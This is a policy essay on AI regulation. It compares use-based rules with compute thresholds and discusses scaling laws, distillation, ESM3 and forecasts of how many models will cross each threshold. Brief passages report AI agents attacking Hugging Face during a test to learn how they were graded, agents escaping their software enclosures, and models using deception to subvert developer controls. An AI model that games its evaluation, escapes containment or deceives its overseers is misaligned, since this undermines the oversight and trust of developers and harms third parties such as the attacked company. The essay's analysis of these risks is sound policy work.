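Howard sharply distinguished building a model from using one. He reasoned that since a model can do no harm until someone uses it, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The premise is true in that a file of numbers does nothing until a computer runs it. But developers run their models constantly during development, training agents by having them attempt tasks and testing them by giving them tools. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test to find out how they were being graded. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents had escaped the software enclosures meant to contain them.

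A law on medical devices or lending would not have covered any of these tests. A supporter of use-based rules could reply that a test is a use, and that a company should pay for the damage its agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan now propose. That would deal with compensation, but a rule requiring precautions beforehand would also have to specify which models or tests need them, by compute or some other criterion.

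The existing size-based laws do not fully cover testing either. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that California's law counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls as a critical safety incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk, but only outside testing. The exclusion makes sense for tests designed to provoke deception, because otherwise every successful test would produce an incident report. It is harder to justify when a test spreads to another company's computers.

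Regulating applications is also difficult when a developer uses a model only internally. The model may write the company's software or help with its research, but it has no customers, and by Ng's definition it is still technology. A legislature could treat internal research as a regulated use, but the usual lists of risky applications, such as medicine, hiring and credit, do not include it. California's law covers such models by requiring large frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use.

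Theft is harder to address with rules on applications, because a thief is unlikely to follow them. Howard grants that outsiders could obtain a model's parameters through bribery, blackmail or hacking, and could then copy them for almost nothing. He argues that powerful models should therefore not be confined to a few companies, since they will leak to the least scrupulous people. The risk of theft is also a reason to require good security, however imperfect, from whoever holds the parameters. Only the developer can provide that security, and it must do so before the theft. Rules on pathogens similarly require a laboratory to lock up its samples whatever it plans to do with them.

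A developer can do even less after publishing a model's parameters. Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama on other people's computers the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty blender. It also cannot stop users from removing the safety training, a weakness of open models that Ng himself raised in arguing against SB 1047. A company that hosts a model can look for patterns of misuse and close accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building safety into the model. But developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use at all, as Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

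The last chance to examine such a model while its developer can still change or withhold it is therefore before publication, when most of its applications do not yet exist. This does not mean that a regulator should block publication. Ball, who has since advised the Trump administration on AI, thought in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, though he expected this could change. But a government that waits for applications has no occasion to check a model's risks before it is published.

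Governments under pressure may step in at this stage even if no law provides for it. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened over the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority to block it or a defined threshold for acting. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". With a written rule on models, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to do.

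### The burden of regulating uses

Rules on how AI is used can apply to far more businesses than rules on models. A size threshold covers the few companies that train the largest models, while a rule on AI in hiring may cover every employer that buys the software. Ball opposes size thresholds and would instead regulate the largest AI developers as companies, but he also objects that many use-based laws require paperwork before any harm has occurred. He cites Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI and the EU's requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights. Businesses throughout the economy must follow these new procedures on top of existing laws, although regulators have not yet decided what responsible use looks like in each industry.

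This criticism is fair for laws that work mainly through assessments, but use-based regulation can work in other ways. Ball himself supports enforcing existing laws against harmful uses and wants regulators to set measurable standards for the industries they oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their 2025 essay that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply with or without AI. A bank that discriminates by race in lending breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and the law applies without a separate AI assessment. Ng's proposal to increase duties with reach would also spare small firms. He compares it to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, which requires more of large employers than of small ones.

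Ball's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under purely use-based regulation, the police would have to respond to each fraud at the taxpayer's expense, and the developer would have little or no duty to prevent them. General liability law might not help much, since courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable. Wang and colleagues point out that telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned over the phone. But a telephone maker has no practical way to stop those calls, while a developer that hosts its own model could notice thousands of similar frauds coming from a few accounts and shut them down.

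## Whether training compute tracks danger

If some models are dangerous before anyone builds an application with them, a legislature may have good reason to regulate models, but it then has to decide which ones. Ng's second premise is that training compute is a poor way to choose them.

Training compute tracks danger only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Researchers have measured the first relationship across hundreds of models. The second is much harder to measure because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with the models' capabilities.

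### From compute to capability

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A common version is

loss ≈ F + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. F is the error that remains however large the model becomes. In the best-known estimate, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, both exponents are about 0.3. Ten times as many parameters therefore roughly halves the second term, and ten times as many tokens roughly halves the third. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer that spends more on both gets a lower loss by a predictable amount. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from much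 smaller training runs.

A lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues), a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes loss from capability, the ability to complete real tasks. It finds that loss changes smoothly with compute, while capability changes unevenly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) mentions tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these tasks even larger models improved again. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how they are scored. A model whose arithmetic gets steadily closer to the right answer scores zero until it is exactly right.

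*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It separated the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the three factors together left about 47% unexplained.

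On average, ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to about 69%, but individual models varied widely. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one from the same company trained with 10²⁶. The first would be well below the European threshold, and the second would be at the American one.

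Compute mattered more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their data, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best at the end. These percentages explain why the best models improved, but they do not measure how well compute would rank two leading models released in the same month. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published one. When the researchers repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. They had left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding these models made frontier progress depend somewhat less on scale.

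A regulator looking for the few most capable models will find most of them among those trained with the most compute. Compute would be much less useful for sorting the thousands of other models by ability, so it suits a threshold near the frontier better than one far below it.

MMLU-Pro mostly tests academic knowledge, which is not what worries legislators. But scores on different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank the same models and reports a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that does well on academic questions is therefore likely to be better than average at writing code, and probably at attacking software. The correlation is imperfect, so a model could still be ordinary overall and exceptional at one dangerous task.

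### From capability to danger

A more capable model can do more harm, but the likelihood of harm depends heavily on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more risk from more capable models. Many abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, help attackers as well as defenders. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people. But a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler think nobody can yet say which effect is larger.

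The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what else they need, and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that finds software vulnerabilities may lower the total risk if banks and hospitals get it first, but the same model, with the same training compute, may raise the risk if criminals get it first or if the hospitals cannot afford the repairs.

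Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. These imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

A developer's precautions also change a model's risk without much affecting its training compute. Two models may have used the same compute even though only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. This safety training can make a large difference for a model that the developer hosts, but it makes less difference for an open-weight model, since users can remove it.

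### Hooker's argument that the relation is changing

Sara Hooker developed Ng's second premise at length in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She granted that increasing compute had been the most reliable way to improve models for a decade, but argued that the gain from each unit of compute depends on other factors, which were changing fast.

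Developers who remove duplicate and low-quality text can train a model on less data without losing performance. They can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by training it to follow instructions or connecting it to a search engine. A new design could change the relation between training compute and performance again, as the transformer did after 2017. On a public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters averaged about 39% at the start of the period Hooker examined and about 77% two years later.

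Hooker also gave examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But these examples compare models by parameters, while the laws use training compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon used about five times as much compute as the small Llama, although it had more than twenty times as many parameters. The example is still evidence against compute as a measure of capability, but much weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

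Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. A legislature that sets a compute threshold is in effect predicting that dangerous abilities will appear at about that scale. Scaling laws predict only loss well, and researchers often base them on fewer than a hundred models. Skill at writing code has improved steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Hooker found that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

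Heim and Koessler suggest a rationale based on the size of existing models. They wrote in mid-2024 that frontier models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the European threshold covered the leading models of the day and the American one covered only models that did not yet exist. This does not show that any particular danger begins at either threshold. A government worried about unfamiliar abilities could reasonably start with models larger than any before, but it would then have to keep raising the threshold, which is a problem in itself.

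A single threshold also treats different kinds of models unequally. According to Hooker, models for code and biology need less compute than general language models, while a model that covers many languages needs more to do equally well in each. A threshold could therefore cover a harmless multilingual model and miss a dangerous specialist one. President Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

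### Small models and ordinary crimes

If small models can do serious harm, a high threshold will miss them. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that scored above a given level and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% dropped about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

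Puri then estimated the computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with faked images. Puri used real cases to set the scale of each campaign, such as the number of posts in a disinformation effort. Puri then measured what it took to generate each piece of text, audio or imagery on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions thousands of ways. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign studied.

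The study supports Ng's claim that people can do harm with small models, but it is weaker evidence about training thresholds because it measured size in parameters. A developer can improve a small model by training it on more tokens, which takes more compute, so a tenfold fall in parameters need not mean a tenfold fall in training compute. The leaderboard also closed in March 2025, so its data ended well before the paper appeared. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

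The attack estimates show only that an attacker could afford to run the models, not that the models would succeed. Puri says that nobody has fully established whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, though there is some evidence that they are. In one experiment Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

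Even if every campaign worked, most would do far less harm than the catastrophes that the American state laws are meant to prevent. Voice-cloning fraud can ruin a family, but it falls far short of the laws' definition of a catastrophe. A threshold that misses a small fraud model has failed only if it was meant to deal with fraud. Such misses show that governments also need other laws, and defenders of thresholds agree.

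A government also could not stop such crimes by restricting compute more tightly without blocking some ordinary commercial and scientific work. Puri measured several such jobs, including transcribing customer calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures, and each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns.

### What the count leaves out

Some methods raise a model's capability without adding much to its official training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher can also provide the probability it gave every other token, which is much more informative. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI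 policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team.

A student model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might learn from a teacher model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If the law counts only the student's own training, the student falls below both the European and American thresholds, although much of its ability comes from a model above them. A company that trains both models already has duties because of the teacher, so the student's exclusion matters more when a different company trains the student or when someone publishes the student's parameters.

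European rules partly close this gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission counts the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. A company can easily apply this rule when it distills its own model, but a firm that trains a model on a competitor's outputs may not know how much compute the competitor used. The American state laws do not mention the original model's compute.

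Inference compute raises capability in a different way, by letting a model attempt a problem many times. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repetition helps most when success is easy to recognise. An attacker knows at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, but may have no way to tell which of 20 recipes for a toxin is correct. A modest number of repetitions also will not help much if the model has almost no chance on any one attempt.

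Developers can also train a model to use its extra thinking time well. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The laws would count this training as only a small addition to the total, despite how much it improved the model, and would not count the longer thinking.

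Heim and Koessler estimated that such improvements after the main training run can help as much as 5 to 20 times more compute, and suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future ones. They did not expect the improvements to let a model overtake others trained with hundreds of times more compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are right, a tenfold allowance would be too small.

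Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run is now out of date. They gave it because later training usually added about 1% to the compute and had rarely added more than 14%. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, later training took about a fifth as much compute as the main run, and Epoch AI expected such training to overtake the main run soon. The state laws' decision to count later training looks better now than it would have in 2024.

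Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relying on the main training run would lose their effect if companies found other ways to make progress. More companies could then produce leading models, and regulators could no longer find them by watching a few very large training runs. Epoch AI agreed that compute was becoming a worse proxy but still expected the most advanced capabilities to come from the developers who spend the most on it. Reasoning training works best on a model that is already strong, and the largest developers can also distil models and run long inference. These uncounted methods are therefore more likely to make the ranking of models less precise than to reverse it.

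### ESM3, a specialist below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by EvolutionaryScale. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its intended function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design medicines, and some researchers fear that others could use it to design toxins or alter viruses. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of the European threshold.

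Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should nevertheless regulate the family as a systemic risk. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements in several steps can together make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing all of them would be less than 1%. Raising four of the chances to 70% would increase the overall chance to 3%, almost four times as high.

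These percentages only illustrate the reasoning. Qureshi and colleagues rated ESM3 from its documentation, without testing it on any of the steps, and call the ratings subjective. Other researchers they cite think current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real risk, partly because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. ESM3 may therefore be a dangerous model that the threshold should cover, or it may be safe enough to leave out.

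The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the criteria in the EU AI Act mention biological sequences as a type of data to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which the Act defines as having "significant generality" and performing many distinct tasks. The Act does not say whether many tasks within biology are enough, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that they are not. Their criteria are more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, which appears to mean human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. However, the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could adopt a broader reading and designate ESM3.

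The main obstacle to regulating ESM3 is the definition of a general-purpose model. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁴ would not bring ESM3 under the rules unless the Commission also changed how it interprets that definition.

Compute matters for the version that is easiest to misuse. EvolutionaryScale has published only the smallest of the three ESM3 models, which has 1.4 billion parameters and used the least compute. It has the least control over this version, and keeps the larger two behind a service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues attach the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP to the small model, but it belongs to the largest. Even if the small model had trained on all 771 billion tokens in the data set, the formula would give only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk, and well below the 10²³ that President Biden's order set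 for biological models.

A much lower threshold for biology might not solve this. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts the abilities of specialised biological tools as well as it predicts those of language models, because data quality matters more for them. Such tools also need about a hundred times less compute, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories.

### Compute as a first filter

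Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and still defend compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that testing and risk assessment should then determine what precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues similarly describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent support.

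One of the main advantages of training compute as a measure is that a company can estimate it before training begins, because large runs have to be planned in advance. The company cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists, or count its users until it is released. If the parameters will need protection from theft, the company should know this before training produces anything worth stealing.

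Compute is also relatively hard to dispute. The number of operations is the same whatever chips perform them, as Hooker acknowledges, and a cloud company can check roughly how many a customer used without seeing the model's data or design. This check is less useful when a developer owns its data centres. A developer could use less compute to avoid the law, but with the same methods it would usually get a worse model. By contrast, a developer trying to stay below a limit on a test score could train its model to fail the test.

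Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments. A company that can spend $70 million on one training run can probably afford to write a safety report. The cost of a run of a given size will fall as chips improve.

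Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a full ecological assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though some of these platforms may be harmless.

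This defence answers the claim that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because a filter does not have to be perfect, but it does not justify every duty that a law might impose. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties should be. They would allow some early precautions, such as better security, provided the developer could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

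### How many misses a filter can afford

A filter can err by subjecting a harmless model to scrutiny or by letting a dangerous one through. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that people differ in which error they are more willing to tolerate, and cites the compute used for the main training run as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to release a model, and much the same reasoning applies to a filter. If missing a dangerous model costs L times as much as examining a harmless one, an examination is worthwhile whenever the odds of danger are greater than 1 to L. For example, if an examination costs $1 million and would prevent one in ten $1 billion disasters, L is 100, and the examination is worthwhile for any model with more than about a 1% chance of causing such a disaster. Harm this large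 justifies examining many models that turn out to be harmless.

A very low threshold would require examining far more models, because most models are below the frontier. If ten models above a threshold each had a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a thousand below it each had a 0.02% chance, the ten would contain 0.5 dangerous models on average and the thousand would contain 0.2. Examining only the ten, about 1% of the models, would catch about 70% of the dangerous ones. Examining the rest would cost a hundred times as much and find less than half as many dangerous models, and much of the cost would fall on small developers. Nobody knows the real probabilities, though. If the chance for a small model were 0.2%, the thousand would contain two dangerous models on average, and the threshold would catch only a fifth of the total.

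Missing a dangerous model also matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, each dangerous model the filter catches removes a separate source of risk. But someone planning an attack can choose a capable open-weight model that falls below the threshold, however carefully developers have tested the others. A filter for misuse therefore needs a way to add dangerous models below the compute threshold.

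A compute threshold also needs good tests to follow it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how many test attempts without a failure a regulator should require before approving a model. The regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay. If an unsafe model would fail one attempt in a hundred, 915 attempts are enough. If it would fail one in ten thousand, the regulator needs about 92,000.

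### Whether the laws use compute only as a filter

President Biden's order came close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, since it required reports but did not set a standard that the model had to meet. SB 1047 was further from their recommendation, because its requirements for a means of shutdown and a yearly audit would have applied even if a developer's tests had found nothing worrying. Compute and cost together would have determined which precautions the bill required, so Ng's objection to compute as a measure of risk has more force against SB 1047 than against the order.

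As written, the EU AI Act allows the threshold to work as a filter, because developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the one clear cutoff in a law whose other terms are vague, and because the Commission has limited staff to examine models below it. The duties to reduce risks and secure the model also begin once a model is classified, before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler consider this acceptable if the detailed rules let the necessary precautions depend on test results.

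The laws in California, New York and Illinois use a training compute threshold to decide which models they cover. Crossing the threshold alone brings mainly disclosure duties, which are light enough that a crude measure is acceptable. The heavier duties depend on revenue, which does not measure the danger of a particular model. A company cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model is safe, but wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden where only the lighter duties apply.

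The same laws come closer to treating compute as conclusive for models below the threshold, because no test result can bring such a model under them. If tests showed that the published version of ESM3 could help someone start an epidemic, none of the three laws would require its developer to do anything about it.

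## What happens to a fixed line as AI gets cheaper to train

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays fixed until somebody changes it, but the price of those operations and what a developer can do with them change every year. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model, so a dangerous model can end up below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and larger budgets put more models above it, including many that have become ordinary. A legislature cannot correct both errors by moving the threshold, because lowering it would cover more ordinary models and raising it would miss more dangerous ones.

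### How fast abilities fall below the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that r was about 3, so a tenfold fall would take about 2.1 years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the American threshold, would take 10²⁵, the European threshold, by early 2029.

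Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency was growing about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor was between 2 and 50. At tenfold growth, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by 90% in one year. The same drop takes 3.3 years at the low end of Ho's range and seven months at the high end.

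The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. That is the right quantity for judging a threshold, since the threshold would miss even a single model efficient enough to fall below it. But the 60× estimate depends on how much weight the author chose to give each level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× per year from the cost of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but this is only indirect evidence about training.

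Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and they can tune models to do well on the tests used to measure capability. Some of Ho's earlier work assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this could have made the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast. One of the cleaner comparisons is between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that training efficiency grew by a factor of between 2 and 5 a year.

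The gains may also not reach small developers. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, and found it 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements also work best at large scale, the computation needed for a given ability may fall quickly from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations but take much longer to come within a university laboratory's budget. These experiments used far less computation than the laws' thresholds, though, and Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the progress anyway.

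Some recent models show the drift directly. Epoch AI publishes a table of training compute alongside each model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
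| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 less than nine months later with about a seventh of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 15 times a year. Comparing it with Grok 4 instead would give about 150 times a year, so a single pair of models is weak evidence of the rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is also just 3% below the European threshold, well within the estimate's margin of error, so the model may be above it.

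A new ability usually appears first in a model above the threshold and reaches models below it later. The delay gives governments and defenders some warning. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. But GPT-5 suggests the warning may not always come. It scored higher than Grok 4 and the other leading models of the summer it was released, and if the estimate is right, it was below the American threshold.

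### How fast ordinary models rise above it

The price of computation falls more slowly. If a dollar buys 37% more operations each year, a training run of fixed size takes about seven years to become ten times cheaper. An older Epoch AI estimate, in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, is 6.9 years. Epoch AI now finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, a tenfold drop in price takes 5.8 years, and the range implies 4.5 to 7.5 years. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

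Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in 2024. That cost would therefore fall to about $7 million around 2030. A developer who only wants to match what such a run could achieve in 2024 would also benefit from better training methods. With cheaper chips and efficiency growing tenfold a year, the cost would drop from $70 million to $1 million in about 19 months, or in nearly three years if efficiency grew threefold a year.

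Bigger budgets have pushed models past the thresholds faster than cheaper chips have. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. A developer that keeps to the fivefold trend goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in 17 months, but one with a fixed budget needs almost six years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most models that cross a fixed threshold in the next few years will probably come from companies like Anthropic, which the laws already cover.

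These companies can also train many models at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a laboratory with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 simultaneously. Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the European threshold. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, though it needed much of that capacity to serve its users.

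### How many models have crossed

Four models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, and 24 by the end of 2024. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33, and 22 more that might be above the threshold. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI describes the training run for Grok 4, which came later that summer, as the largest known.

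In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models past each threshold by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

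| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast a month later. Its central forecast was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by 2030.

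Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020–2023, and every count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they built the method from data for the same years. The forecasts for 2025 look reasonable so far. The 33 models known by the middle of the year had already reached the bottom of the range for 10²⁵, and the number with estimates above 10²⁶, three, matched the bottom of the range for 10²⁶.

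Nobody outside the companies can properly check the forecasts for 2026. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or most other recent closed models. The older estimates are uncertain too. The mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the current figure for GPT-5. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 article explaining why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The European Commission should have a better count, since developers must notify it of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

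Growth may have been slower than forecast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough from ever larger training runs, and Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If developers have focused on efficiency instead, fewer harmless models will have crossed the line, but a greater number of dangerous ones may be below it.

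The burden of covering too many models depends on what the law requires for each one. Under the American state laws, a company that is already covered mainly has to publish another transparency report for each additional model. The European duties are heavier, and the Commission has few people to enforce them. It gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The Act doesn't cover some of these, such as models released only in China, but companies that modify a covered model could add to the total.

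### Which way to move the number

Dean Ball compared compute thresholds with American banking law in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 piece for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The law regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings more regulation. AI companies, by contrast, want to cut their compute costs anyway, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

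Ball thought governments would have to either keep raising the threshold or leave it alone and end up supervising much of the industry. If they kept raising it, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. He saw little safety benefit in covering only the largest companies, because they already took safety seriously. That claim is harder to believe since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball was still willing to keep reporting requirements for frontier models, which are close to what the state laws now impose based on compute alone.

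SB 1047 would have let regulators adjust its thresholds. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, the startup advocacy group Engine (2024) argued that officials might raise a threshold to keep up with frontier models, or lower it because developers could achieve more with fewer resources, and that either change would show the threshold was arbitrary. Engine expected more companies to be affected in both cases. But raising a threshold removes models from the law, so it would bring in more companies only if the industry grew faster than the threshold.

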